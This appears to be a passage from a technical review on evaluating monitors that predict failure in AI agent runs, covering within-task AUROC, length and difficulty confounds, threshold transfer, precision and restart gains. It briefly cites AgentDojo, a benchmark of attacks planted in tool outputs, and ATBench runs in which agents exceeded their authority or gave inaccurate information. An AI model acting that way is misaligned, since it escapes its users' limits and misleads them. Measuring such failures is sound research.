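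A developer can also train a monitor to ignore difficulty. *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (Wang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that predicts failure in coding runs and restarts them. According to Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues, its training includes pairs of successful and failing runs of the same task, which the task's difficulty can't help it tell apart. The system also learns from progress on the task's tests and raises no alarms in the first 20 steps, when the evidence is weakest.

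Training a monitor on pairs of runs on the same task is sensible, but it only helps if the runs contain a signal that predicts failure. When Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues trained a ranker only on such pairs from SWE-agent, its within-task AUROC was 0.526 after one turn and 0.547 after five, where 0.5 is chance. A monitor trained this way still needs to be tested within tasks, preferably at the steps where it is allowed to fire.

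### The agent's identity is another clue

Comparing different agents' runs of the same task controls for the task's difficulty but not for differences between the agents. Shi and Assunção (2026), in *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?*, studied seven models that each attempted 500 software issues once. They trained predictors on the text of the runs without naming the issue or the model. For comparison, they scored each issue by how many of 16 other models failed it, and each model by its average failure rate.

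| Score | Pooled | Same issue | Same issue, weaker model failed | Same issue, stronger model failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Issue difficulty | 0.924 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Model's failure rate | 0.567 | 0.724 | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| Predictor, last eight steps | 0.624 | 0.604 | 0.678 | 0.415 |
| Predictor, full prefix | 0.630 | 0.610 | 0.687 | 0.416 |

All scores are for runs still in progress at step 20. The predictors had apparently learned to recognise the weaker models by their style of work. Their AUROCs on runs of the same issue were about 0.61 overall but fell below 0.50 when the stronger model failed. A predictor that detects signs of failure in the run itself should score above 0.50 whichever model failed. Adding the full-prefix predictor to a score that already accounted for the issue's difficulty and the model changed pooled AUROC by −0.001.

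These predictors were fairly simple. Most used word frequencies, and the others were small fine-tuned language models, so a more capable predictor might find more signs of failure. Outcomes do vary between runs by the same model on the same issue. In a separate set of repeated runs by two older Llama models, Shi and Assunção attributed 42% of the variation in outcomes to such differences and 53% to the difficulty of the issue. Some of that 42% may be impossible to predict early, because a run can go well until a chance mistake near its end.

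### Run length as a false cue

Failing coding runs tend to be longer than successful ones. *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (Majgaonkar, Fei and colleagues, 2025) reports this for three agents, whose failed runs also varied more in length. One likely reason is that an agent stops once it has a working solution, while a stuck agent may continue until it reaches the step limit. Harder tasks also tend to need more steps, whether or not the agent solves them.

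A monitor can score well just by counting steps if failing runs last longer than successful ones. Suppose all successful runs finish within 20 steps and all failing runs reach a limit of 50. Counting steps gives an AUROC of 1, although the count doesn't measure what the agent did. The token-limit rule in De Negri and colleagues' tests used length in the same way on single responses. In *RESCUE*, one robot monitor's AUROC fell from 0.979 to 0.637 once the researchers controlled for episode length.

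A step count can help detect failures. If successful runs almost never last beyond step 20, a run still going at step 21 is probably failing, and a user can stop it with a simple step limit. A more elaborate monitor is useful only if it detects failures that the step limit would miss or catch later.

Whether long runs fail more often depends on what the comparison holds fixed. Mehtiyev and Assunção (2026) analysed 9,374 runs by 19 agents on the same 500 tasks in *Beyond Resolution Rates*. Failing runs were longer than successful ones when they compared one agent's runs across tasks, but shorter when they compared different agents on the same task. They also found that agents that gather more context and check their work more tend to succeed, which could explain why the successful agents took more steps. The first comparison doesn't control for task difficulty, and the second doesn't control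 for differences between agents.

Comparing attempts at the same task at the same turn removed almost all of the early length signal. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues built a predictor from the number of tokens and turns so far in the Laguna runs. Its pooled AUROC beat that of the best activation probe by 0.03 to 0.09 at every checkpoint from turn 1 to turn 10, but its within-task AUROC was only 0.502 to 0.503. After one turn, much of the text is probably the task description, which is the same for every attempt, so a token count can identify the task before the agent has done much.

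Failures can also be unusually short. In Bulut's maths data, the within-problem signal was concentrated in three of the 22 problems. In two of those, the wrong answers were four to six times shorter than the correct ones because the model had answered without reasoning. A monitor that treats greater length as a sign of failure would rate these wrong answers as less likely to be failures than the correct ones.

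### Checkpoints at a fraction of the final length

Many studies report how well a monitor predicts failure 25% or 50% of the way through a run. A live monitor can't identify these points, and choosing them can also leak the final length into the score. Suppose one run succeeds after 20 steps and another fails at a limit of 80:

| | Final length | Steps seen at 25% | Steps seen at a fixed checkpoint |
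|---|---|---|---|
| Successful run | 20 | 5 | 10 |
| Failing run | 80 | 20 | 10 |

At the 25% checkpoint, a monitor that counts steps gives the failing run the higher score because that run is longer overall. The evaluator used the final length to decide how much of each run to show, so the step count at this checkpoint is always a quarter of the final length. At step 10, both runs get the same score. The problem affects any score that tends to grow with the number of steps, such as a count of errors or visited states, even if the monitor never uses length directly.

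*Automata from Agent Traces* uses checkpoints of this kind. Halfway through the SWE-agent runs, its features had 92% of their full-run AUROC. The paper argues that the monitor measures more than length, because length alone had an AUROC of 0.659 on SWE-agent, compared with 0.790 for the structural features. This comparison supports the claim for complete runs, but it doesn't remove the leak from the earlier checkpoints.

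Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues measured the leak with their rebuilt version:

| What the predictor sees | Pooled AUROC |
|---|---|
| First 25% of the run | 0.630 |
| A fixed number of turns, similar to the average at 25% | 0.566 |
| A fixed number of tokens | 0.571 |
| Only the final length of the run | 0.614 |

Holding the number of turns constant removed about half of the monitor's advantage over chance. The remaining advantage was measured on runs pooled across tasks, so it could still come from differences in task difficulty.

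Checkpoints set at a fraction of the final length sometimes give similar results to checkpoints at a fixed number of tokens. *Geometric Signatures of Reasoning* (2026) used single text responses to predict whether models of three sizes would answer questions correctly. The AUROCs were 0.88, 0.77 and 0.88 after 20% of the response, and 0.88, 0.80 and 0.84 after 64 tokens. The early signal therefore did not depend on knowing the final length. It may have depended on the difficulty of the questions, because each question had only three responses, which were usually all right or all wrong.

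An evaluator can avoid the leak by matching runs on elapsed steps. At step 10, the evaluator compares only the runs still in progress, and the monitor has the first ten steps of each. A run that has already ended can't be stopped, so leaving it out is correct. But the remaining runs are a different sample at each checkpoint, with fewer easy tasks later on. To test whether a signal really grows over time, the evaluator needs to follow a fixed set of runs, as Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues did.

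Checkpoints can also be grouped by cost instead of step count. In *StopLoss*, Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026) describe a small monitor that reads the last three actions and results of a coding run. They sorted checkpoints into four groups by the amount already spent and calculated AUROC within each group. A step counter scored only 0.471 to 0.528. The main version of the monitor scored 0.622 on runs of one GPT agent and 0.561 on runs of a Claude agent from the same benchmark.

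The monitor also had an AUROC of 0.642 on the GPT agent's runs at its first check, at step 5, when every run had taken the same number of steps. This is good evidence that it learned more than run length. But the study had only one run per task and agent, so it can't show whether the monitor was detecting failing runs or hard tasks. EarlyEval's pooled score of up to 0.72 before the first action shows that task difficulty alone could account for a score of this size.

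### Where a difficulty signal is useful

Pooled scores are still useful. If someone has 500 tasks and a limited number of tokens, knowing which tasks the agent is likely to solve helps them decide where to use the tokens. They make this decision before a run starts, so the predictor doesn't need to distinguish good runs of a task from bad ones.

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues tested this by replaying recorded runs under a fixed budget:

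1. A policy chooses a task.
2. The replay draws one of the agent's recorded runs of that task at random and charges its token cost to the budget.
3. If the run succeeded, the task counts as solved and leaves the pool. Otherwise the policy may choose it again.
4. The replay ends when the budget runs out, and the score is the number of tasks solved.

With two million tokens, a policy that took the tasks in turn solved 53 of Qwen's tasks on average. A policy that favoured tasks with a high estimated chance of success per token solved 162. Its initial estimates came from the success rates of the other model, Laguna. An oracle that used Qwen's true success rates solved 173.

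Part of that advantage came from knowing each task's average cost, which the policy took from the full set of recorded runs and a user wouldn't have. Taking tasks in turn ignored cost. Success rates from another agent can also mislead the policy. On SWE-rebench, it solved 46 tasks when it started with estimates from the SWE-agent models, but 53 when it started with no estimates and learned as it went.

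The researchers then added an alarm to the policy on 250 of Laguna's tasks. The finite-state monitor scored each run after five turns, and the replay stopped runs that scored above a threshold chosen on the other 250 tasks. Only the tokens a run had used before it was stopped counted against the budget. With the alarm, the policy solved 0.6 to 4.2 fewer tasks, depending on the budget, but none of these differences was distinguishable from zero. Using the alarm without choosing tasks by their chance of success led to 17 to 49 fewer solved tasks than choosing tasks that way without the alarm, and did no better than taking tasks in turn.

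The researchers simulated alarms with a known within-task AUROC to find out how accurate a monitor would have to be for early stopping to help. Early stopping began to help at an AUROC of about 0.84 with a budget of ten million tokens and about 0.93 with five million. The early monitors they had tested reached only 0.50 to 0.55.

A tight budget probably raises the requirement on the monitor because the policy uses the budget on tasks that the agent usually solves. Few of those runs fail, so stopping failures saves little, and the monitor has many chances to interrupt a successful run. When the monitor made most of its errors on harder tasks, the requirement rose to between 0.90 and 1.00. On SWE-rebench, even a perfect monitor did not help with budgets of two to ten million tokens, but it did help with 25 million.

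These thresholds apply to alarms after five turns, in a setting where the user can always move on to another task. They don't apply directly to someone who cares about one particular task, or to a monitor that prevents a harmful action. A later alarm might be more accurate, but it would save fewer tokens.

A monitor that detects only difficulty could also be useful. The oracle needs earlier attempts, which a new task doesn't have. When Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues predicted failure from the task's text and repository alone, pooled AUROC was only 0.598 on SWE-agent, while their monitor reached 0.722 after ten turns. The monitor may therefore detect difficulty during the run that the description doesn't show, and stopping could then be worthwhile. Better predictions before the run would make such a monitor less useful. The study cites a predictor by Ge and colleagues that reached 0.841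 on unseen coding tasks without data from any run.

### Testing for a within-task signal

The most direct test is to run the same agent on each task several times. Only tasks with at least one success and one failure contribute to within-task AUROC. If each run succeeds independently with probability *q*, the chance that *r* runs include both outcomes is 1 − *q*ʳ − (1 − *q*)ʳ.

| Chance of success per run | Both outcomes in 4 runs | Both outcomes in 10 runs |
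|---|---|---|
| 50% | 88% | 99.8% |
| 90% | 34% | 65% |
| 99% | 4% | 10% |

Repeated runs are therefore most informative on tasks that the agent solves about half the time. The result comes from such tasks and is little evidence about tasks the agent almost always or almost never solves.

An evaluator can estimate in advance how many tasks the test needs. If the monitor has no within-task signal, the standard error of its within-task AUROC is

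√(Σ *F*ᵤ*S*ᵤ(*F*ᵤ + *S*ᵤ + 1) / 12) / Σ *F*ᵤ*S*ᵤ.

To have an 80% chance of distinguishing a true AUROC of 0.55 from 0.5, a test needs a standard error of about 0.018 (0.05/2.8). With ten runs per task, it needs about 115 tasks if each has five successes and five failures, or about 320 if each has nine successes and one failure. Twenty tasks are too few to reliably distinguish such a weak monitor from one that performs at chance.

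If repeated runs cost too much, the evaluator can compare the monitor with predictors that don't use the run's content. One should use only the task, such as its text, its difficulty tier or other agents' results on it. Another should use only the number of steps so far and, if the data include several agents, a third should use only the agent's identity. The evaluator should then measure how much the monitor improves prediction when combined with these predictors, since two predictors with the same AUROC may contain different information.

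Measures that depend on the failure rate should also be compared with the result of raising an alarm on every run. *Automata from Agent Traces* reports an F1 score (which combines precision and detection rate) of 0.904 for its monitor on SWE-agent. Because 84.3% of those runs failed, raising an alarm on every run would have scored 0.914.

A difficulty baseline can score each run by the failure rate of the other runs of the same task. Leaving out the run being scored keeps its own outcome from leaking into its score, but Bulut points out that this distorts comparisons within a task. On the easier Django task, one of ten runs failed. The failing run gets a failure rate of 0 because the other nine all succeeded, while each successful run gets 1/9 because the failure is among the others. The failing run therefore always scores lower, and within-task AUROC is 0 instead of 0.5. For the within-task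 comparison, every run should get the same task average.

The evaluator should also put all runs of a task in either the training set or the test set. Otherwise the monitor can learn from the training runs that a task is hard and use that to predict failure in the test runs.

The evaluator should also group runs by task when calculating confidence intervals, because repeated attempts at the same task are not independent. For example, with ten runs of each of 50 tasks, the evaluator draws 50 tasks at random with replacement, keeps all ten runs of each task drawn, and recalculates the result. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results is the 95% confidence interval. Resampling individual runs instead would usually make the interval too narrow.

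Resampling individual runs can make a confidence interval much too narrow. On LiveClawBench, about 70% of the variation in outcomes lay between combinations of task and model. With ten runs per combination, a standard formula from survey statistics gives a variance for the overall failure rate 1 + 9 × 0.7 = 7.3 times as large as if the runs were independent. The 500 runs would then give about as much information as 68 independent ones, and the correct interval would be about 2.7 times as wide as one from resampling runs. The same dependence between runs affects AUROC, though the size of the effect will differ.

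Tasks from the same code repository resemble each other, so a single task is sometimes too small a unit to resample. Liang and colleagues therefore resampled whole repositories. One of their two benchmarks covered only three repositories, and they warn that its confidence intervals should be interpreted with caution. Adding more tasks from the same three repositories would do little to make those intervals more reliable.

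## Checking whether a threshold holds on other tasks and agents

An evaluator usually tests a monitor on a few agents and one set of tasks, but a company may then use it on a new task or with a newer model. The monitor's ranking might carry over, meaning that failing runs still tend to score higher than healthy ones. Its operating point might also carry over, meaning that the same threshold still gives about the same detection and false-alarm rates.

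### How a shift in scores changes the false-alarm rate

Suppose a monitor has watched 20 healthy runs and five failing runs by one agent, with these highest scores:

| Highest score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy runs | 3 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Failing runs | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

With a threshold of 7, the monitor raises a false alarm on one healthy run in 20. The company then switches to a model whose longer messages add 4 to every score.

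| Setting | Threshold | AUROC | False-alarm rate | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 7 | 0.915 | 5% | 60% |
| New model, every score 4 higher | 7 | 0.915 | 40% | 100% |
| New model, threshold reset | 11 | 0.915 | 5% | 60% |
| A model with every score 4 lower | 7 | 0.915 | 0% | 0% |

AUROC stays the same because adding a constant to every score doesn't change which of two runs scores higher. The problem in the last row is the easiest to overlook, because a monitor that never fires has a false-alarm rate of zero and draws no complaints.

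### Moving a monitor to another model

Dubey calibrated a monitor on healthy runs of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and used it on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, with the same tasks, tools and plan for injecting failures. AUROC was 0.527, close to chance, and the monitor raised an alarm in 75% of healthy runs. Recalibrating the monitor on healthy Llama runs raised AUROC to 0.885.

The problem here went beyond the threshold, since resetting a threshold cannot change AUROC. Dubey's monitor learns to predict the next step of a healthy run and adds up its prediction errors. Recalibrating it therefore means relearning what a normal step looks like. Adding up the errors probably made the transfer worse. If a new model's ordinary style raises every step's error slightly above the allowance, the sum keeps growing in a healthy run until it passes the threshold.

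Calibration explains the Llama result well, because the same runs became easy to rank after the monitor was recalibrated. The cause is less clear for a second transfer, from the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to a 3-billion-parameter one. AUROC also fell to chance there, but recalibration raised it only to 0.556. The smaller model's failures may be hard to detect with this monitor.

Rankings based on tool use may carry over better. *Automata from Agent Traces* trained failure predictors on one model's customer-service runs and tested them on another's, using four models and three groups of tasks. The mean AUROC was 0.786 across models, compared with 0.877 when training and test runs came from the same model. The predictors' features include how often a run visits each state, which may vary less between models than their wording does. However, the models attempted tasks from the same benchmark,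 so some of the cross-model performance may come from what the predictors learned about task difficulty. AUROC also doesn't measure the false-alarm rate that a threshold set on one model would give on another.

Exact checks avoid this problem because they have no threshold. Dubey took the checks that recompute a total and look for required tool calls, and applied them unchanged to 120 Llama runs. They caught all 110 failures and raised no false alarms in the ten healthy runs. Ten runs are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate, since the true rate could be as high as 31%. The checks also carry over only to tasks with the same requirements.

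### Good ranking with few detections

On AFTraj-2K, the dataset of multi-agent runs, Dubey's monitor detected only 4.8% of failures at a 5% false-alarm budget, although its AUROC was 0.745. Dubey concludes that the ranking carried over to another project's agents but the operating point did not.

Much of the shortfall comes from how soon the runs ended. The detection counts below are calculated from Dubey's percentages, and the middle row is calculated by subtraction.

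| Steps left after onset | Failing runs | Detected |
|---|---|---|
| 3 or fewer | About 470 | 0 |
| 4 to 8 | About 248 | About 10 (4%) |
| 9 or more | 53 | 27 (51%) |
| All | 771 | 37 (4.8%) |

If monitors of this kind cannot detect failures that leave three steps or fewer, their detection rate cannot exceed about 39%, even with recalibration.

Lack of time is probably not the only reason for the 4% detection rate in the middle row. In Dubey's own runs with a Gemini model, a median of four steps remained after onset, and the monitor still detected 38% of failures. The threshold may have been too high for the agents in the middle row, or the failures may have changed those agents' behaviour less than Dubey's injected failures did.

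The actual false-alarm rate on the 1,111 healthy runs would help distinguish between these explanations. If it was far below 5%, a lower threshold would catch more failures within the budget. If it was close to 5%, the monitor detected failures about as often as random alarms would, and resetting the threshold would not help.

On ATBench, a benchmark of agent runs labelled safe or unsafe, the same monitor detected 31.1% of unsafe runs. This was more than six times the share it detected on AFTraj-2K, though its AUROC was only slightly higher, at 0.779. It caught 50.8% of runs in which the agent exceeded its authority, but 3.8% of those in which the agent gave inaccurate information. A new task with a different mix of failures would therefore give a different detection rate even if the scores of healthy runs stayed the same.

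AUROC can't predict these differences because it averages over every pair of failing and healthy runs, while the detection rate at a 5% false-alarm rate depends only on the share of failing runs that score higher than 95% of the healthy ones.

### PrefixGuard on four benchmarks

*PrefixGuard* trains a separate monitor for each benchmark. For training, it labels a prefix positive if the run fails and at most three steps remain. It evaluates how well the monitor ranks prefixes using average precision, which averages the precision as the threshold is lowered and the monitor finds more of the positive prefixes. A random score has an average precision equal to the share of positive prefixes.

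The *PrefixGuard* project page gives these results for one type of monitor, with thresholds set for a 10% false-alarm budget:

| Benchmark | Average precision | Random score | Realised false-alarm rate | Failing runs with any alarm | Failing runs with an early alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena, web tasks | 0.900 | 0.363 | 7.9% | 28.7% | 0.7% |
| τ²-Bench, customer service | 0.696 | 0.089 | 8.9% | 97.9% | 19.2% |
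| SkillsBench, coding | 0.533 | 0.092 | 10.5% | 95.4% | 3.9% |
| TerminalBench, command line | 0.557 | 0.070 | 10.1% | 96.5% | 17.8% |

An alarm counts as early if more than three steps remain. WebArena has by far the highest average precision and the lowest detection rates.

Average precision depends on how common positive prefixes are. WebArena runs last 8.6 steps on average, so the last few steps make up a large part of each run. *PrefixGuard* derives the highest average precision any monitor could reach if only some positive prefixes contain visible signs of failure. If half do, the limit is about 0.76 on WebArena and 0.58 on TerminalBench. A monitor could therefore score much higher on WebArena while recognising the same share of warning signs.

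Another likely reason is that 92% of the WebArena runs fail, so most negative prefixes must come from the earlier parts of failing runs. A monitor can rank the positive prefixes above these by detecting that a run is nearly over, but that doesn't help it tell a failing run from a successful one.

The thresholds kept false-alarm rates within or close to the budget. With a 5% budget, the actual rates were 1.6% on WebArena and 4.4% to 4.6% on the other three benchmarks. With a 20% budget, they were 15.1% to 20.5%. The WebArena rates are imprecise because only about 39 of its 493 test runs would be successful at the overall success rate, so each false alarm adds about 2.6 percentage points.

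Each monitor was trained, calibrated and tested on runs from a single benchmark, so these results show that a threshold can hold on new runs from that benchmark, but not whether it would hold on a different benchmark.

The detection rate also depends heavily on which alarms count, so it helps to check this before comparing published rates. In an eight-step run, only an alarm at steps 1 to 4 counts as early. On TerminalBench, the monitor's detection rate is 17.8% if only early alarms count and 96.5% if alarms at any step count. On SkillsBench, counting alarms at any step gives 95.4%, but on average only 1.7% of a failing run remained at the first alarm, with missed failures counted as zero.

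### Precision and the failure rate

A change of task usually changes the failure rate too, and with it the precision, as explained earlier. If a share π of runs fail,

precision = π × detection rate / (π × detection rate + (1 − π) × false-alarm rate).

On SWE-agent's coding runs, the monitor in *Automata from Agent Traces* has a precision of 85.9% and a detection rate of 95.5%. Its precision is only 1.02 times what flagging every run would achieve, because 84.3% of the runs failed.

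The same figures imply a false-alarm rate of about 84%. Of 1,000 such runs, 843 fail and the monitor flags about 805 of them. At a precision of 85.9%, it flags about 937 runs in all, so about 132 of the 157 successful runs set off false alarms.

The table compares this monitor with an invented one that detects 80% of failures and raises false alarms on 10% of successful runs.

| Share of runs that fail | Precision of flagging every run | Precision of the invented monitor | Precision of the SWE-agent monitor |
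|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 30% | 6% |
| 50% | 50% | 89% | 53% |
| 83% | 83% | 98% | 85% |

Both monitors have high precision when 83% of runs fail, but when only 5% fail, seven in ten of the invented monitor's alarms are false and the SWE-agent monitor is almost useless.

When 84.3% of runs fail, flagging every run gives 84.3% precision, so even a monitor with perfect precision reaches only 1.19 times that baseline. A low ratio therefore does not by itself prove that a monitor is poor. The 84% false-alarm rate is much stronger evidence against the SWE-agent monitor.

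The same calculation changes the order of the benchmarks in *PrefixGuard*. The failure rates below are for each full dataset, and the precisions are for test runs at the 10% budget.

| Benchmark | Runs that fail | Precision | Ratio to flagging every run |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 92.1% | 97.4% | 1.06 |
| SkillsBench | 72.5% | 96.7% | 1.33 |
| TerminalBench | 67.8% | 95.2% | 1.40 |
| τ²-Bench | 33.7% | 85.1% | 2.53 |

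The WebArena monitor has the highest precision, mainly because almost every run fails. The τ²-Bench monitor's alarms are the most informative, even though its precision is the lowest. Anyone comparing monitors across tasks should therefore start with the detection and false-alarm rates, then calculate precision for the failure rate they expect in use.

### What has to match between test and deployment

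Gao proposes that every claim about an alarm rate should specify eight things. The examples in the last column are invented.

| Field | What the evaluator fixes | A mismatch that would undermine the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Target | The event to predict | Testing on failed tasks, then using the monitor to catch data leaks |
| Observability | The information available at that point | Using tool results in the test that the live monitor can't see |
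| Identity | What must not appear in both calibration and test data | Putting attempts at one task in both |
| Timing | When the monitor reads its score | Scoring after an action in the test but needing an alarm before it |
| Unit | What counts as one false alarm | Testing single attempts when users care about tasks with ten attempts |
| Comparator | The simpler method to beat, and its resources | Comparing with a weak word count |
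| Calibration | The runs and the rule that set the threshold | Calibrating on an older model |
| Cost | Computing, review time and harm from interruptions | Assuming that reviews are free |

If any of these changes, applying the old result assumes that the change makes no difference, and that assumption needs testing.

Gao applied these requirements to four sets of data. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks planted in tool outputs, Gao calibrated and tested the monitors on different tasks but with the same agent. Gao set thresholds on 100 independent healthy cases, with a false-alarm budget of 10%. A monitor of the model's activations then raised false alarms on 14 of 75 healthy test cases, or 18.7%. When Gao combined the activations with text features and another model's forecasts, the rate was 20.0%. These rates are per case, and each case covers ten attempts.

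If the calibration and test cases had come from the same distribution, the chance of 14 or more false alarms would have been about 0.2%. So the new tasks probably changed the scores, even though the model and code were the same.

A pooled rate can also hide where the false alarms occur. At the 5% budget, a monitor using text features and another model's forecasts raised two false alarms in the 75 healthy cases (2.7%). Both were among the 14 healthy cases from tasks that used the chat program Slack (14.3%). With so few cases, the true Slack rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 43%. All of the monitor's detections at this budget were also in Slack tasks, so the pooled result gives almost no evidence of how well the monitor works on other tasks.

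Gao separates three reasons why a threshold may fail:

- There may be too few independent healthy runs to set it. This happened on a set of web tasks with only 23.
- The failing runs may not score high enough to stand out at a low false-alarm rate. In a test that predicted whether a model would refuse a request, which did not involve an agent, AUROC was 0.935 but the detection rate at the 5% budget was 72%.
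- The scores may change between calibration and use, as they probably did on AgentDojo.

More calibration runs solve only the first problem. The second needs a better signal, and the third needs healthy runs from the new setting. None of Gao's four tests met all the requirements for a valid alarm policy. He chose them as case studies, so they don't show how often monitors fail in general. Two did show a clear benefit from reading activations.

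If a mismatch is found late, the analysis can be repeated without the affected cases, as Gao did for the refusal test. Of its 969 test requests, 207 had also appeared in the training data, which broke the identity requirement. On the other 762, the activation monitor's detection rate at the 5% budget was 70.7%, compared with 71.9% on the full set, so the overlap had not produced the result.

### A procedure for a new task

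An evaluator who wants to use an existing monitor on a new task or agent can proceed as follows:

1. Write down the event to detect, the unit for counting false alarms and the budget before looking at any scores.
2. Collect healthy runs under the conditions of actual use. Dubey's list includes the model's temperature, the tools and the response times as well as the model itself.
3. Divide the runs by task into calibration and test sets, so that no task is in both.
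4. If the monitor learned what is normal from the old agent, retrain it on some of the new healthy runs. Set the threshold on other calibration runs. For a 5% budget this takes at least 19 healthy runs, or 59 independent ones for the stronger guarantee explained earlier.
5. Fix the monitor and its threshold, apply them once to the test set, and report the realised false-alarm rate with its confidence interval. Five false alarms in 100 independent healthy runs, for example, are compatible with a true rate of 1.6% to 11.3%.
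6. Report the detection rate on failing runs, the failure rate, and how many steps usually remain after onset.
7. Give all these results for each task and agent before any average.

If the realised rate exceeds the budget, the evaluator can set a new threshold but then needs fresh test runs to check it. Changing the model, prompt or tools is a reason to repeat the procedure.

The last step matters even when the average is within budget. Suppose the company in the first example keeps both models in use and sets one threshold for all 40 healthy runs. The lowest whole-number threshold within a 5% budget is 10, with these results:

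| | False-alarm rate | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 0% | 0% |
| New model | 5% | 60% |
| Both together | 2.5% | 30% |

In the combined row, the monitor stays within budget and catches 30% of failures overall, but none of the old model's. With separate thresholds of 7 for the old model and 11 for the new one, it would catch 60% of each model's failures at a 5% false-alarm rate for each.

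## Deciding whether an alarm is worth acting on

A false-alarm budget limits how often a monitor interrupts healthy runs, but whether the interruptions do any good depends on what happens after the alarm. Restarting a failing run helps only if the new attempt succeeds, and restarting a healthy run can turn a success into a failure.

### What a restart gains and loses

Suppose 500 of 1,000 runs would fail without intervention. A monitor detects 90% of the failing runs and raises false alarms on 10% of the healthy ones, and every alarm restarts the task from the beginning. This restarts 450 failing runs and 50 healthy ones. If a restart succeeds 80% of the time, the agent gains 360 successes from the first group and loses 10 from the second. The net gain is 350 successes, or 35 percentage points.

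In general,

gain = failure share × detection rate × restart success − success share × false-alarm rate × restart failure.

If *R* is the chance that a restart succeeds, the gain in this example is 0.45*R* − 0.05(1 − *R*), or 0.5*R* − 0.05.

| Restart success | Gain from restarting on alarms | Gain from restarting every run |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | −5 points | −50 points |
| 10% | 0 | −40 |
| 50% | +20 | 0 |
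| 80% | +35 | +30 |

*Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer* (Jain and Vedam, 2026) derives the same formula and uses the same rates. The monitor classifies 90% of runs correctly in every row, so its accuracy can't be used to tell which row applies. In the last row, restarting every run would gain 30 points without a monitor, so the monitor adds only 5. An evaluator should therefore compare a monitor with both never restarting and always restarting.

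The gain is positive when the success rate of restarts exceeds the share of alarms that are false. In the example, 50 of the 500 alarms are false, so the break-even success rate is 10%. The break-even rate is much higher for an agent that rarely fails. The monitor in an earlier example raised 75 correct alarms and 475 false ones in 2,000 runs, so acting on them would produce a gain only if restarts succeeded more than 86% of the time.

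The formula assumes that monitoring adds no overhead, that a restart returns the task to its original state, and that a restart is as likely to succeed after a correct alarm as after a false one. The last assumption usually fails when a benchmark mixes easy and hard tasks. If an agent always solves half of the tasks and never solves the other half, the average restart success is 50%, so the formula gives a perfect monitor a gain of 25 points. The true gain is zero, because every failing run is on a task that the agent never solves. Jain and Vedam therefore calculate the values separately for each task and model before averaging them.

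A more general rule, which avoids the assumption, is that acting on alarms raises the success rate if the flagged runs succeed more often after the response than they would have without it. FailFast-RestartSmart, a system by Wang and colleagues, predicts failure in coding runs and restarts them. With a false-alarm target of 25%, its monitor stopped 194 of 500 runs by a Qwen model. According to the paper's percentages, 80 of those runs would have succeeded and 114 would have failed. Fresh attempts succeeded in 58 of the 80 cases (73%) but in only 23 of the 114 (20%). Restarting therefore raised the number of successes among the flagged runs from 80 to 81, a gain of 0.2 percentage points over all 500 runs.

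### Waiting improves the evidence but uses up the budget

A monitor that waits sees more of the run, but leaves fewer steps for a new attempt. Let *F*(*t*) be the chance that a fresh attempt has succeeded by step *t*, and *B* the step limit. For a run that is still going at step *t*, the chances of success are:

- if it continues: (*F*(*B*) − *F*(*t*)) / (1 − *F*(*t*))
- if it restarts with the remaining steps: *F*(*B* − *t*)

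This example uses an invented task with a limit of 30 steps. A fresh attempt succeeds by step 5 in 10% of cases, by step 10 in 40%, by step 20 in 55%, by step 25 in 58% and by step 30 in 60%. The monitor's rates are also invented, and they improve as it processes more steps. The last two columns give the extra successes per 100 runs.

| Decision at step | Success if continued | Success if restarted | Monitor's detection and false-alarm rates | Gain, restart all unfinished runs | Gain, restart on alarms |
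|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 33% | 55% | 60%, 20% | 13.0 | 11.4 |
| 20 | 11% | 40% | 90%, 10% | 13.0 | 14.1 |
| 25 | 5% | 10% | 95%, 5% | 2.2 | 3.7 |

At step 10, the monitor misses so many failing runs that a simple timer does better. At step 25, it is nearly perfect, but only five steps remain for a new attempt. The best choice here is to wait until step 20 and then restart if the monitor raises an alarm. Restarting at step 10 is better than continuing to the end but worse than waiting, so the value of continuing has to include the option to restart later.

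The number of steps a restart gets can determine whether restarting is better than continuing. In run B, the alarm came at step 10 of at most 16, when the chance of success was a little under 20%. The agent had needed five steps to reach its first edit, so a fresh attempt in the remaining six steps would probably do worse than continuing. A restart with a new budget of 16 steps would have a 60% chance of success. Undoing the bad edit at step 5 might also be better than continuing, because the agent would keep what it had learned from reading the files.

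Jain and Vedam describe two agents whose records of failed tests are identical so far. One will certainly finish at the next step, and the other will never finish its current attempt but might succeed after a restart. No rule that uses only those records can make the best choice between continuing and restarting for both agents.

### A restart rule that suited only one model

Jain and Vedam ran a coding agent 194 times on 19 issues from SymPy, a Python library for symbolic mathematics. After every action, tests outside the agent's workspace checked whether it had solved the issue. In the first experiment, GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek V4 Flash each attempted seven issues five times, with up to 30 model calls per attempt. They then used the recordings to calculate what would have happened if the agent had abandoned each unfinished attempt after 16 calls and started again with the remaining 14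 calls. This restart rule depends only on the number of calls, so the calculation doesn't test a monitor that reads the run.

| Runs | One attempt of 30 calls | Restart after 16 calls | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luna, first seven issues | 82.86% | 85.14% | +2.29 points |
| DeepSeek, same issues | 68.57% | 26.29% | −42.29 |
| Luna, seven new issues | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Luna, five harder new issues | 4% | 0% | −4 |

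The gain of 2.29 points comes from a single failed attempt. By call 16, Luna had solved five of the seven issues in every attempt. On the sixth, four of the five attempts had succeeded within 14 calls, and the other was still running at call 16 and later failed. Luna never solved the seventh. Replacing the failed attempt with a new one that succeeds at the same 4/5 rate therefore adds 1/7 × 1/5 × 4/5, or 2.29 points. The researchers had also chosen 16 calls because it gave the best result on these same runs.

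DeepSeek lost so much because it usually solved issues after call 16, and the timer stopped attempts that would have succeeded. Different models therefore needed different restart times, even with the same tasks and tools.

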